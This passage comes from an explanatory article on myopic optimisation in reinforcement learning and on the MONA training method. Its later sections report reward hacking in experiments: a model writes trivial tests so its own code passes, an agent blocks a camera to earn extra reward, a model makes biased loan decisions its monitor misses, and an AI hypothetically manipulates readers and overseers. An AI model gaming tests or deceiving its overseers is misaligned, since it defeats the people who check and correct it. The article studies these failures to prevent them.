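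Computer scientists call such a problem a contextual bandit, where the context is the state that the agent sees before it chooses. Training that scores a language model's single answers to unrelated prompts has the same form. In the standard version, each context is drawn independently at random. The cancellation also holds when contexts depend on earlier contexts, as long as the agent's actions don't influence them. For example, today's weather affects tomorrow's, but an umbrella seller's choices don't affect the weather.

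### Sobel's conditions

Some problems reduce to a single step even though actions do affect the next state. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three main conditions:

- The reward is a term for the current state plus a term for the current action, r(s, a) = L(s) + K(a).
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the current state.
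- The agent can go on repeating the best action of the one-step problem forever.

To see how they work, write out the return and move each state's term one step earlier, so that it stands beside the action that led to that state:

$$L(s_0) + \big[K(a_0) + \gamma L(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[K(a_1) + \gamma L(s_2)\big] + \gamma^2\big[K(a_2) + \gamma L(s_3)\big] + \dots$$

The agent can't change L(s₀), because it is already in that state. The expected value of each bracket depends on one action only, so the agent can maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately. At every step it should choose the action with the highest

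$$u(a) = K(a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\mid a\big].$$

The current state does not appear in this formula, so the same action is best in every state. The repeated button problem has this form. L is −10 when a bill is due and 0 otherwise, K is 1 for a press and 0 for leaving the button alone, and u(press) is therefore 1 − 10γ. That is why the threshold of 0.1 did not depend on whether a bill was due.

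In an example with three actions, a café takes in 12 more on a busy day than on a quiet one. Each day the owner can buy no advert, a small one for 3, or a large one for 6. The chance that the next day is busy depends only on this choice.

| Advert | Cost today | Chance of a busy day tomorrow | u at γ = 0.5 | u at γ = 0.7 | u at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | **1.20** | 1.68 | 2.16 |
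| Small | 3 | 60% | 0.60 | **2.04** | 3.48 |
| Large | 6 | 90% | −0.60 | 1.56 | **3.72** |

The owner should buy nothing if γ is below 0.625, the small advert if it is between 0.625 and about 0.83, and the large one above that. The owner doesn't need to consider the day after tomorrow, because tomorrow's advert will determine how busy that day is.

An agent that maximised immediate reward would never buy an advert, because every advert costs money today and brings nothing in until tomorrow. Sobel still calls the solution "myopic", by which he means that we can deduce it from a static problem (one with no time in it) whose score may count the next state. The café owner with γ = 0.9 has a one-step utility, u, that differs from the one-step reward. Unlike Q*, u can be specified beforehand, because to write it down we need to know γ and how adverts affect tomorrow's custom, but we don't need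 to solve the long-run problem.

Sobel extends the result to games with several players, where the long-run problem reduces to a one-shot game. If each player's choice in the one-shot game is the best reply to the others' choices, repeating those choices is an equilibrium of the long-run game. Several models of competition between a few large firms meet the conditions for this result.

### A correction and some extensions

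Four years later, *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* (Köchel, 1985) gave a counterexample showing that Sobel's assumptions were slightly too weak to guarantee that the myopic policy is optimal. Köchel offered several ways to strengthen or change the assumptions so that the policy is optimal from every starting state.

The one-step choice can be wrong in the long run when the starting state rules out the best action. Suppose licensed work pays 5 a day, odd jobs pay 2 and training pays 1. Training earns the worker a licence for the next day, licensed work keeps it valid, and a day of odd jobs lets it lapse. Both the reward and the next state depend only on the action. Licensed work is the best action in the static problem, and a worker who has a licence can repeat it forever. A worker who starts without one can choose only odd jobs or training,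 and odd jobs rank higher in the static problem. But odd jobs forever are worth 2/(1−γ), while a day of training followed by licensed work forever is worth 1 + 5γ/(1−γ), which is more whenever γ is above 0.25. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 20 and 46. The static ranking is wrong in these cases because it ignores how an action affects which actions are available later.

This difficulty disappears if every action is available in every state. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, makes that assumption and studies an agent that maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. The best action is again the same in every state. In the café, the best action is the large advert, which earns an average of 0.9 × 12 − 6 = 4.8 a day, compared with 4.2 for the small advert and 2.4 for none.

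Real problems will rarely have exactly this form. A café might be a little more likely to be busy tomorrow if it was busy today. Kantawala therefore makes small changes, of size ε, to both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The average reward of any fixed policy then changes by at most Cε, for some constant C. The average for the previously best policy falls by at most that much, and the best achievable average rises by at most that much, so the old policy falls short of the new best average by at most 2Cε per step. The proof gives no value for C, so the café owner can't use it to judge whether a 5% dependence on today's business is small. It also doesn't guarantee that the old action is still the best one.

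In *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*, Sobel and Wei (2010) identify further classes of problems that can be solved as a series of static problems. In one class, the reward is homogeneous in the state, so multiplying the state by a factor multiplies the reward by a fixed power of that factor. They apply their results to investment and revenue management.

An investor whose reward each year is the square root of their wealth illustrates why homogeneity helps. Each year, the investor chooses between a safe asset that multiplies wealth by 1.04 and a risky one that multiplies it by 1.69 or 0.64 with equal probability, independently of earlier years. A year in the safe asset multiplies every later reward by about 1.02. A year in the risky one multiplies it by 1.3 or 0.8, which is 1.05 on average. Current wealth and later investment decisions scale the expected rewards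 from both options equally, so they don't affect which is better. The risky asset is therefore better every year, at any level of wealth and any positive γ for which the discounted sum is finite.

### Choosing among channels that keep changing

The device that looks for a free radio channel poses a harder problem. In the simplest version, it picks one channel at each step, finds out whether that channel is free, and receives a reward of 1 if it is. Its choice doesn't affect the channels, but it does affect the information the device has about them. The observation gives the chosen channel's chance of being free at the next step (p₁₁ if it was free, p₀₁ if it was busy), but the device has only older estimates for the other channels.

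This is an example of a restless bandit, a set of slot machines that change whether or not anyone plays them. For machines that change only when someone plays them, John Gittins found in the 1970s that one can compute a score for each machine from that machine alone, and that playing the machine with the highest score is always best. No comparable rule exists for restless bandits in general, and solving them exactly is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists.

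Even so, the greedy choice is best surprisingly often. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proved that if p₁₁ is at least as high as p₀₁, picking the channel most likely to be free is optimal for any number of channels and any discount factor. Under this policy, the device stays on a channel as long as it is free. When the channel is busy, the device puts it at the back of the queue and moves on to the next. The device only needs to know which of p₁₁ and p₀₁ is larger, not their values.

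Like the gap bound, the proof compares an immediate loss with a later gain, but it limits the gain much more tightly. Suppose two channels are free with probabilities x and y, where x is higher. Picking the worse one lowers the expected immediate reward by x − y. Ahmad and colleagues show that it can add at most γ(x − y) later, which is too little to make up for the loss. They imagine two devices that go round the same circle of channels, one a place ahead of the other, and meet the same pattern of free and busy channels. Either the two end up on the same channel, after which they behave identically, or time runs out. In both cases the device in front can have collected at most one reward more than the other.

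If p₁₁ is lower than p₀₁, so that free channels tend to become busy and busy ones free, the greedy choice is still best with two or three channels, or when γ is at most one half. With four channels it can fail. In one counterexample, p₁₁ is 0.1, p₀₁ is 0.9, there is no discounting, and four steps remain. The channels are free with probabilities 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The greedy policy earns 2.4019 on average, while a device that starts with the 0.98 channel and is greedy afterwards earns 2.4030.

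The greedy choice fails in this example because a busy channel has a 90% chance of being free at the next step. The remaining three steps are worth about 2.5 if the first channel turns out busy, and about 1.4 otherwise. Choosing the 0.98 channel raises the chance of finding a busy one by one percentage point, which lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.01 and raises the expected later reward by about 0.011. The difference is tiny, and the starting probabilities are unusual, since channels like these are free only half the time in the long run. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the greedy choice can also fail when all channels start from that long-run probability.

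### Sensing several channels at once

When a device can sense several channels in one step, the result depends on what it earns. If it earns 1 for every free channel it finds, the greedy choice is best at any discount factor, provided that p₁₁ exceeds p₀₁. If it can transmit on only one channel, the guarantee holds only up to the limit on γ from Liu and colleagues. In its general form, for k channels out of N, that limit is

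$$\gamma \le \frac{F'_{\min}}{F'_{\max}\big(1-(1-p_{11})^{N-k-1}\big)}.$$

F′ is how much the expected immediate reward rises when one sensed channel goes from certainly busy to certainly free. It can depend on the state of the other sensed channels, and F′min and F′max are its lowest and highest values.

If the device senses only one channel, F′ has no others to depend on, so the two values are equal. With three channels and p₁₁ = 0.8, the limit is 1/0.8 = 1.25. No discount factor exceeds 1, so this agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' result that the greedy choice is always best.

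Suppose the device now senses two of four channels, with p₁₁ = 0.8 and p₀₁ = 0.6. A free channel adds to the reward only if the other sensed channel is busy, and the probability of that is between 0.2 and 0.4. The ratio of F′min to F′max is therefore 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the limit is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

This limit is sufficient but may be far from necessary. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* gives a simpler and stricter limit for tasks of fixed length. That limit is the ratio itself, which is 0.5 in this example. For tasks that never end, the paper's condition does not involve γ and requires d/(1−d) to be smaller than the ratio, where d is the difference between p₁₁ and p₀₁. In the example, d is 0.2 and d/(1−d) is 0.25, so the greedy choice is best at every γ below 1. d/(1−d) equals d + d² + d³ + ⋯, the sum of the shrinking difference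 between two ignored channels over all later steps.

The greedy choice becomes less reliable when the device senses more channels than it can use, because the extra sensing can serve partly to explore. If the first channel is probably free, sensing another adds little to the immediate reward, so the device loses little by picking one whose state will be useful to know later.

For channels with more than two levels of quality, *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2013) shows that picking the best channel is optimal if better channels tend to stay better and the rewards for different levels are far enough apart. Its example has six channels with five levels, which give rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no discounting. The lower three steps in reward must be at least 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the top step at least 0.78. Each step is 1, so the condition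 holds and picking the best channel is optimal, which the gap bound could not have shown.

### Acting in order to learn

The baker's problem was simple partly because the baker's actions didn't affect what the baker knew. Suppose instead that a gambler can play an old machine that always pays 0.6 or a new one that pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. A one-step agent never tries the new machine, because its expected first payout is only 0.5. But one try reveals which kind it is, and the gambler can then play the better machine forever. Trying the new machine is worth 0.5 + 0.8γ/(1−γ) and staying with the old one is worth 0.6 + 0.6γ/(1−γ), so trying is better if γ is above one third.

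Trying the new machine changes the gambler's knowledge but not the machines. That knowledge matters for later decisions, so it is part of the state. In a contextual bandit with unknown rewards, actions therefore affect the next state, and the argument that future rewards cancel out when comparing actions no longer applies.

Mansourifard and colleagues study a similar problem with perishable stock. A seller with goods left over knows exactly how many customers came, while one who sells out knows only that there were at least enough to buy everything. If demand is similar from one day to the next, ordering too much also helps the seller decide what to order tomorrow.

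In the numerical example, demand is 0, 1 or 2 units, and each unsold unit and each missed sale costs 1. If the seller knows that demand has just been 0 and three days are left, the best order is 0 each day. With four days left, the best orders are 0, 0, 1 and 1, unless the seller learns the exact demand along the way. On the third day, an order of 1 has an expected cost of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for an order of 0, so the only reason to order 1 is to learn about demand. If there is a fourth day, this information reduces that day's expected cost from 0.65 to 0.31.

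Finding the best orders this way quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of days. Mansourifard and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule: choose orders to reduce the seller's uncertainty by a set percentage. In their simulations, this does better than minimising each day's expected cost.

An uncertain agent has no reason to explore if its actions don't affect what it learns. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, so making a bad forecast would not help them learn more. *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (Bishop and White, 2021) studies problems in which a hidden process, such as the economy or the weather, affects the agent, but the agent's actions affect neither the process nor what the agent observes of it. The agent's beliefs about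 the process therefore develop in the same way whatever it does. Under broad conditions, if the myopic policy is best when the observations are known in advance, it is also best when the agent has to predict them.

### A test for a given problem

If the choice between any two actions available in the same state never affects what the agent can later do, earn or know, the action with the highest immediate reward is best at every discount factor. If the choice sometimes affects one of these, the agent may have a reason to look ahead, but it does not always have one, as the greedy device with one channel shows.

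Suppose a website shows each visitor one article and earns a reward of 1 for a click. If every visitor is new and the designer knows how often each kind of visitor clicks on each article, the choice of article affects nothing later. If the designer doesn't know the click rates, showing an article helps to estimate them, which gives a reason to explore. If visitors come back and their tastes depend on what they have read, today's article also affects tomorrow's clicks. This is true even if the designer models the site as a contextual bandit and scores every click on its own.

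## One-step rewards that already contain the future

The café owner could choose adverts with a one-step utility because, under Sobel's conditions, each advert affected only the next day. Most problems don't meet those conditions. In principle, the reward for each action can still include its later effects in any problem, but someone has to work out those effects in advance. When the agent is an AI system, a human overseer may do this, scoring each action by how useful it looks.

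### A reward for an agent with γ = 0

In any problem, a far-sighted agent picks the action with the highest Q*(s, a). Now keep the states, actions and probabilities, but pay Q*(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and give this new problem to an agent with a discount factor of 0. If Q′ and V′ are the values in the new problem, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + 0\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[V'(s')\big] = Q^*(s,a).$$

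Both agents rank the actions the same way in every state, so they make the same choices. Every optimal far-sighted agent is therefore also a one-step agent with a different reward.

The second agent needs a discount factor of 0 because its reward, Q*, already includes the discounted future rewards, and a higher discount factor would count them twice. Suppose the button is available at every step and γ is 0.06. The original agent presses it because it values pressing at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 more than not pressing. If the second agent also discounts by 0.06, it subtracts the discounted bill of 0.6 once in the reward and again in the next state. It then values pressing at 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 relative to not pressing, so it doesn't press.

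### Potential-based reward shaping

Programmers often add small rewards to guide a learning agent, such as a bonus for getting nearer to the exit of a maze. A badly designed bonus can change which behaviour is best. An agent that gets a bonus for every step towards the exit, and no penalty for steps away from it, can earn more reward by walking back and forth than by leaving.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe kind of bonus in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole history, the bonuses add up to

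$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect the policies' ranking.

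This guarantee holds for an agent that discounts by the same γ as the bonus. For an agent with a different discount factor, the bonus can change the best choice, and a suitable potential can make a myopic agent act like a far-sighted one. If Φ is V*, the expected reward with the bonus is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Researchers call this difference the advantage of an action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so a one-step agent picks the best action. With V* as the potential, an agent with any other discount factor below 1 also picks it, because the best actions give an expected reward of 0 at every step and any other action gives less.

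For the repeated button at γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| State | Action | Reward r | Q* | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bill due | leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bill due | press | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Bill due | leave | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Bill due | press | −9 | −18 | −8 |

A one-step agent that receives r presses the button in both states. If it receives either of the other two rewards, it never presses.

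The potential doesn't have to be exact. If Φ differs from V* by at most e in every state, the error in each action's bonus is at most γe, apart from an error shared by all actions, which doesn't affect the choice. The one-step agent still chooses correctly when the best action's Q* exceeds the second-best action's by more than 2γe. For the button, that difference is 8, so Φ could be wrong by up to about 4.4 in each state without changing the agent's choice.

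### Approval in place of a sum

Nobody knows V* for most real tasks, but people often have some idea of whether an action is good. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, relies on such judgments. A person watches an agent and gives positive or negative feedback on what it does. The agent learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up predictions over future steps, because the person has already considered where the action leads.

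Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an approach to alignment. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. The approval reward is a one-step utility, but it reflects the future because the overseer considers the action's later consequences when rating it.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval gives up a great deal for little gain in safety. Part of his argument is that the Q* equivalence also works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be any approval score, and define a reward

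$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

If we substitute M for Q in the Bellman equation with reward R, the subtracted term cancels the value of the next state and leaves M(s, a), so M is the Q* of this reward. Suppose an overseer always gives 1 point for leaving the button alone and 0 for pressing it. At γ = 0.9, R is 0.1 for leaving it and −0.9 for pressing it. An agent that never presses it earns a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the approval score. Any one-step training scheme therefore has a far-sighted counterpart with the same best behaviour.

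From this, Ngo concluded that a one-step scheme doesn't rule out long-term planning. If approval reflects long-run consequences, an agent that can work out those consequences will be better at predicting which action gets the highest approval, so planning helps under both schemes.

He also pointed out that training on approval requires more work from the overseer. It is easy to write a program that recognises who has won a game of Go, and reinforcement learning can work out which moves led to the win. To train a champion on approval, the overseer would have to know how good each move is when the agent plays it. An overseer can avoid some of this work by waiting to see what happens before scoring the earlier actions, but the score then depends on the real consequences again.

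Ngo's third point was about manipulation. In his example, as retold by the podcast host Daniel Filan, an AI system has to write a bestselling book, and an overseer rates its first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the book will turn into propaganda for AI, and the overseer either falls for the propaganda or notices only that the book will sell. The overseer then gives the first paragraph high approval, and training reinforces a plan to manipulate the reader.

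Ngo argued that an overseer whose imagination is too vague for this to work couldn't train a capable agent either, because that requires predicting details. To approve of the right bolt months before a rocket is finished, the overseer has to know what the finished rocket will need. Ngo thought predictions good enough for engineering were unlikely to be too poor to reproduce a manipulative text.

### Mistakes in a reward and mistakes in approval

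Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. He defended approval by arguing that small mistakes in it are less dangerous than small mistakes in a reward. For example, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. A person scoring its individual moves would not have approved of the circling.

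In the maze, a mistake in the reward can change the agent's behavior from much farther away than a mistake in the overseer's approval. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 1 per step for standing in a certain corner, while the exit gives 1 once. At γ = 0.99, the corner is worth 100 to an agent already there and about 60 to an agent 50 steps away, so the agent will head for it from all over the maze. If an overseer mistakenly approves of standing in the corner, only an agent that has already reached the corner acts differently. This is compatible with Ngo's equivalence. When the approval M is too high in one state, the matching reward R is too high there but correspondingly too low for the step that leads into that state, so the agent has no extra reason to go there.

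However, this defence works only if the overseer's mistakes are independent. An overseer who wrongly believes that the corner is a wonderful place to end up will approve of every step towards it, so a single misjudged outcome affects the whole route, just as a faulty reward would. Ngo made this objection to Shah's argument, and the danger is real whenever overseers score actions by imagining their results.

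Shah answered that overseers don't always have to judge that way. People often reject an action because it breaks a rule or looks wrong, without forecasting its results. He also expected that overseers could be more capable than the agents they train, for example with help from other AI systems. Ngo doubted that such judgements would be enough to train an agent to do difficult things in the world. Neither had experiments to settle the matter.

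### Where the foresight sits

It is debatable whether any foresight an approval-trained agent shows belongs to the agent, to its objective or to the problem. Evan Hubinger, who has long argued for myopic agents as a protection against deception, argued that it lies outside the agent. He considered a system that learns to give the answers its overseer would give. The overseer may think years ahead, but the system is trained only on how closely its answer matches the overseer's. On his account, the system could do well at long-term tasks while aiming only to match the next answer.

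Hubinger's critics thought this used the word "myopic" too loosely. A system that copies a far-sighted planner one step at a time acts exactly as the planner does, so calling the copy myopic does little to help predict its behaviour. He replied that the same behaviour in training can come from different aims. A system that tries to match its overseer will also copy the overseer's odd habits, while one that pursues the overseer's goal directly will drop them. The critics mostly agreed that a system with the first aim would be valuable, but they didn't expect myopic training to produce one.

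Another objection to Hubinger's view is that any objective powerful enough to get difficult things done in the world may require planning, and that only toy objectives may be truly myopic. If so, a designer can choose who does the planning but can't avoid the need for it.

The Q* equivalence supports part of each position. A one-step objective can reproduce far-sighted choices exactly, so we can't tell from those choices whether the agent does the planning itself. But an agent that plans and one that doesn't can act differently when circumstances change. If the penalty for pressing the button falls from 10 to 0.5 and nobody updates the approval, an agent that follows the old approval still leaves the button alone, while a planner with γ = 0.9 starts to press it.

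### MONA's objective

Google DeepMind's *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single step by flattering a user. MONA targets only multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps to get the high return.

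In each state s, the agent should choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big].$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent doesn't sum rewards over later steps. The overseer may consult experts or commission a research project before giving approval, but should not use the observed results of the action.

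Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, which equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, the agent is optimal for the original long-run problem, by the same Q* equivalence as before. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. It can outperform the expert, which imitation could not do, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step.

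The first of these results also shows that setting γ to 0 provides no protection by itself. If the original reward has a loophole that takes ten steps to exploit, ideal approval for that reward leads the agent through all ten steps. MONA can help only if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward at the end or doesn't approve of the steps that lead to it.

### The control-incentive theorem

MONA's main theoretical claim about safety is about what an agent has reason to influence. Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to those it affects. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through X to something the agent maximises.

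In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward. All those rewards count towards what the agent maximises, so it has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the current choice. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action directly produces, but no later state or reward.

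In the button problem, a press still leads to the bill, which still affects the next reward. But the next reward no longer counts towards the decision to press, so the agent has no incentive to control it. If the overseer foresees the bill and scores a press at −9, the total is −8 and the agent doesn't press the button.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also describes only the incentives the objective creates. Farquhar and colleagues stress that a trained model could carry out a multi-step hack for other reasons, such as goals it acquired elsewhere.

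### The test-writing experiment

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes the tests later used to grade its own program. It first reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program to solve the problem. The data set has 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

For the first step, a fixed copy of the same model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct. It isn't told to consider how well the tests cover the problem. For the second step, the reward is the share of the model's own tests that its program passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The first reward has a tenth the weight of the second. Gemini already solved such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for training to improve it.

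Both methods use the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the reward for the program also influence how the model writes tests, while MONA uses each reward only for its own step. Suppose that trivial tests lower the weighted test score by 0.02 and raise the program's score by 0.3. Trivial tests then raise the total by 0.28 but lower the first reward. This is the button problem with the signs reversed. An agent that discounts the second reward by γ would write trivial tests whenever γ is above about 0.07.

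Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The length penalty encouraged this, because a program that sorted the list was eight characters longer, which raised the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the model more consistently wrote programs that returned a constant. It earned more of the measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on the separate, high-quality tests.

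The experiment is good evidence that the reward for the program caused the trivial tests, since the two methods differed only in whether that reward reached the first step. It is weaker evidence that one-step training leads to good tests. If the first reward measured only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and a one-step agent would have no reason to prefer either. David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, told Filan that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests somewhat higher scores despite its instructions. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA model avoided trivial tests. The team did not run a version that scored correctness alone.

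Lindner argues that the set-up fairly models a human overseer, who would also find ten identical tests strange without being able to say exactly what was wrong. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on a small reward gap in the right direction at the first step. MONA also did not prevent a single-step hack in which the model, whatever the tests, could write a program that listed the expected answers one by one, and it sometimes did.

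### Camera Dropbox

The second experiment uses a much simpler world in which the agent can plan over many steps. Camera Dropbox is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop. It can earn nearly twice as much reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera, which keeps the episode going after one box goes in, and then pushing in both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, so a far-sighted agent benefits from the detour whenever it can finish in time.

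To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy for a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. They used this policy's value function as the approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50, and how much random noise they added to the approval. An agent with a horizon of M steps plans for the actual rewards over those steps and relies on approval for what comes after.

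With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. Noisier approval made agents with short horizons fail at the task more often, so agents needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

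The success at a horizon of 1 is unsurprising, since the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. The results with noise are more informative, because real overseers make mistakes. They also show that foresight from approval can partly replace foresight from planning. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but very noisy approval was more dangerous here than none, because the agent blocked the camera more.

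In another version, the agent had to move up to three boxes to block the camera. When it needed to move more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who knew how many steps the shortest hack takes could therefore choose a safe horizon, but in practice nobody knows this. As with the growing prize, a longer horizon can also lower the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

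The same contrast appeared with a neural network trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Across ten runs each, ordinary PPO led on average to blocking the camera and MONA to the intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. They ran this test only three times. Because the agent had already found the hack, MONA must have changed what training reinforced, not only which strategies the agent happened to try.

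### When approval comes from actual outcomes

A third experiment had the same pattern. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a language model to make biased loan decisions in a way that its monitor missed, and MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval, instead of having the overseer judge the first step directly. The agent being trained still optimised one step at a time, but the hack came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy.

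The control-incentive theorem helps explain this. Once a real outcome determines the approval, a path of arrows runs from the action through later events to something the agent maximises. The agent then again has a reason to control those events, even with γ = 0.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore order the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of actions that would help them do so.
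2. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. The main experiments simulate this kind of approval.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real world, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

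With the last kind of approval, MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment with the frozen copy corresponds to the fourth kind. The third kind is risky too, because traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it will come from a hack.

This ordering is a partial answer to Ngo. Lindner accepts that a manipulative long-term plan can be the best policy even under one-step training. He argues that training is unlikely to find it, because each small change to the model has to earn more approval immediately, and the first steps of a hack usually look strange or useless to an overseer. The Q* equivalence applies to optimal policies and doesn't cover how training reaches them.

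Filan offered a counterexample in which small steps lead to a hack. An AI system makes chemicals, and one of them happens to leave people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer imagines using it, foresees giving a good rating, and so approves of it now. Each slightly stronger version then earns slightly more approval. Lindner did not dispute the logic, but he doubted that such cases are common.

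Lindner and Filan agreed that MONA fails when the overseer foresees the good result but not what is wrong with it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward has no reason to approve of the first step towards it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will disapprove. Lindner considers such partial foresight unlikely in a person thinking a plan through, but more likely in a prediction market. Filan suggested another case, in which the agent sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal, and the overseer can tell that it will succeed but not how.

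### Costs and later work

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose hacks they think developers can usually detect and correct. They expect MONA to reduce performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

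Filan questions the example because Lee took the move seriously and commentators did not dismiss it. He thinks that by looking about ten moves ahead, a person could see the point of many of Go programs' surprising moves. He proposes training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur player and measuring how far it surpasses that player. This would directly measure how much MONA reduces performance in a game where the true reward is known.

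The length of a step also matters, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks within one step. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research assistant, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Steps can get longer as overseers get better at judging long pieces of work.

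The evidence for MONA is still limited to small, artificial tasks. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents could have learned to share the wins at very low prices. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce stable cooperation between them, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner says the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, and that these would be easier now that language models are better at long tasks.

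Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the camera experiment using the published code and data. The ordinary PPO agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These numbers confirm the original account, but they come from the original runs and so don't independently replicate the PPO result.

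Heath's experiments replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to belong to a hack. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings used only one random seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might lead it to the intended behaviour or to blocking the camera.

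## Whether a language model's forward pass optimises a single step

MONA prevents later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, scores each prediction only on the next token, but later scores still influence the internal calculations behind earlier predictions. Later stages of training also reward whole answers and long tasks, in which early tokens affect everything that follows.

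### Predicting a text that already exists

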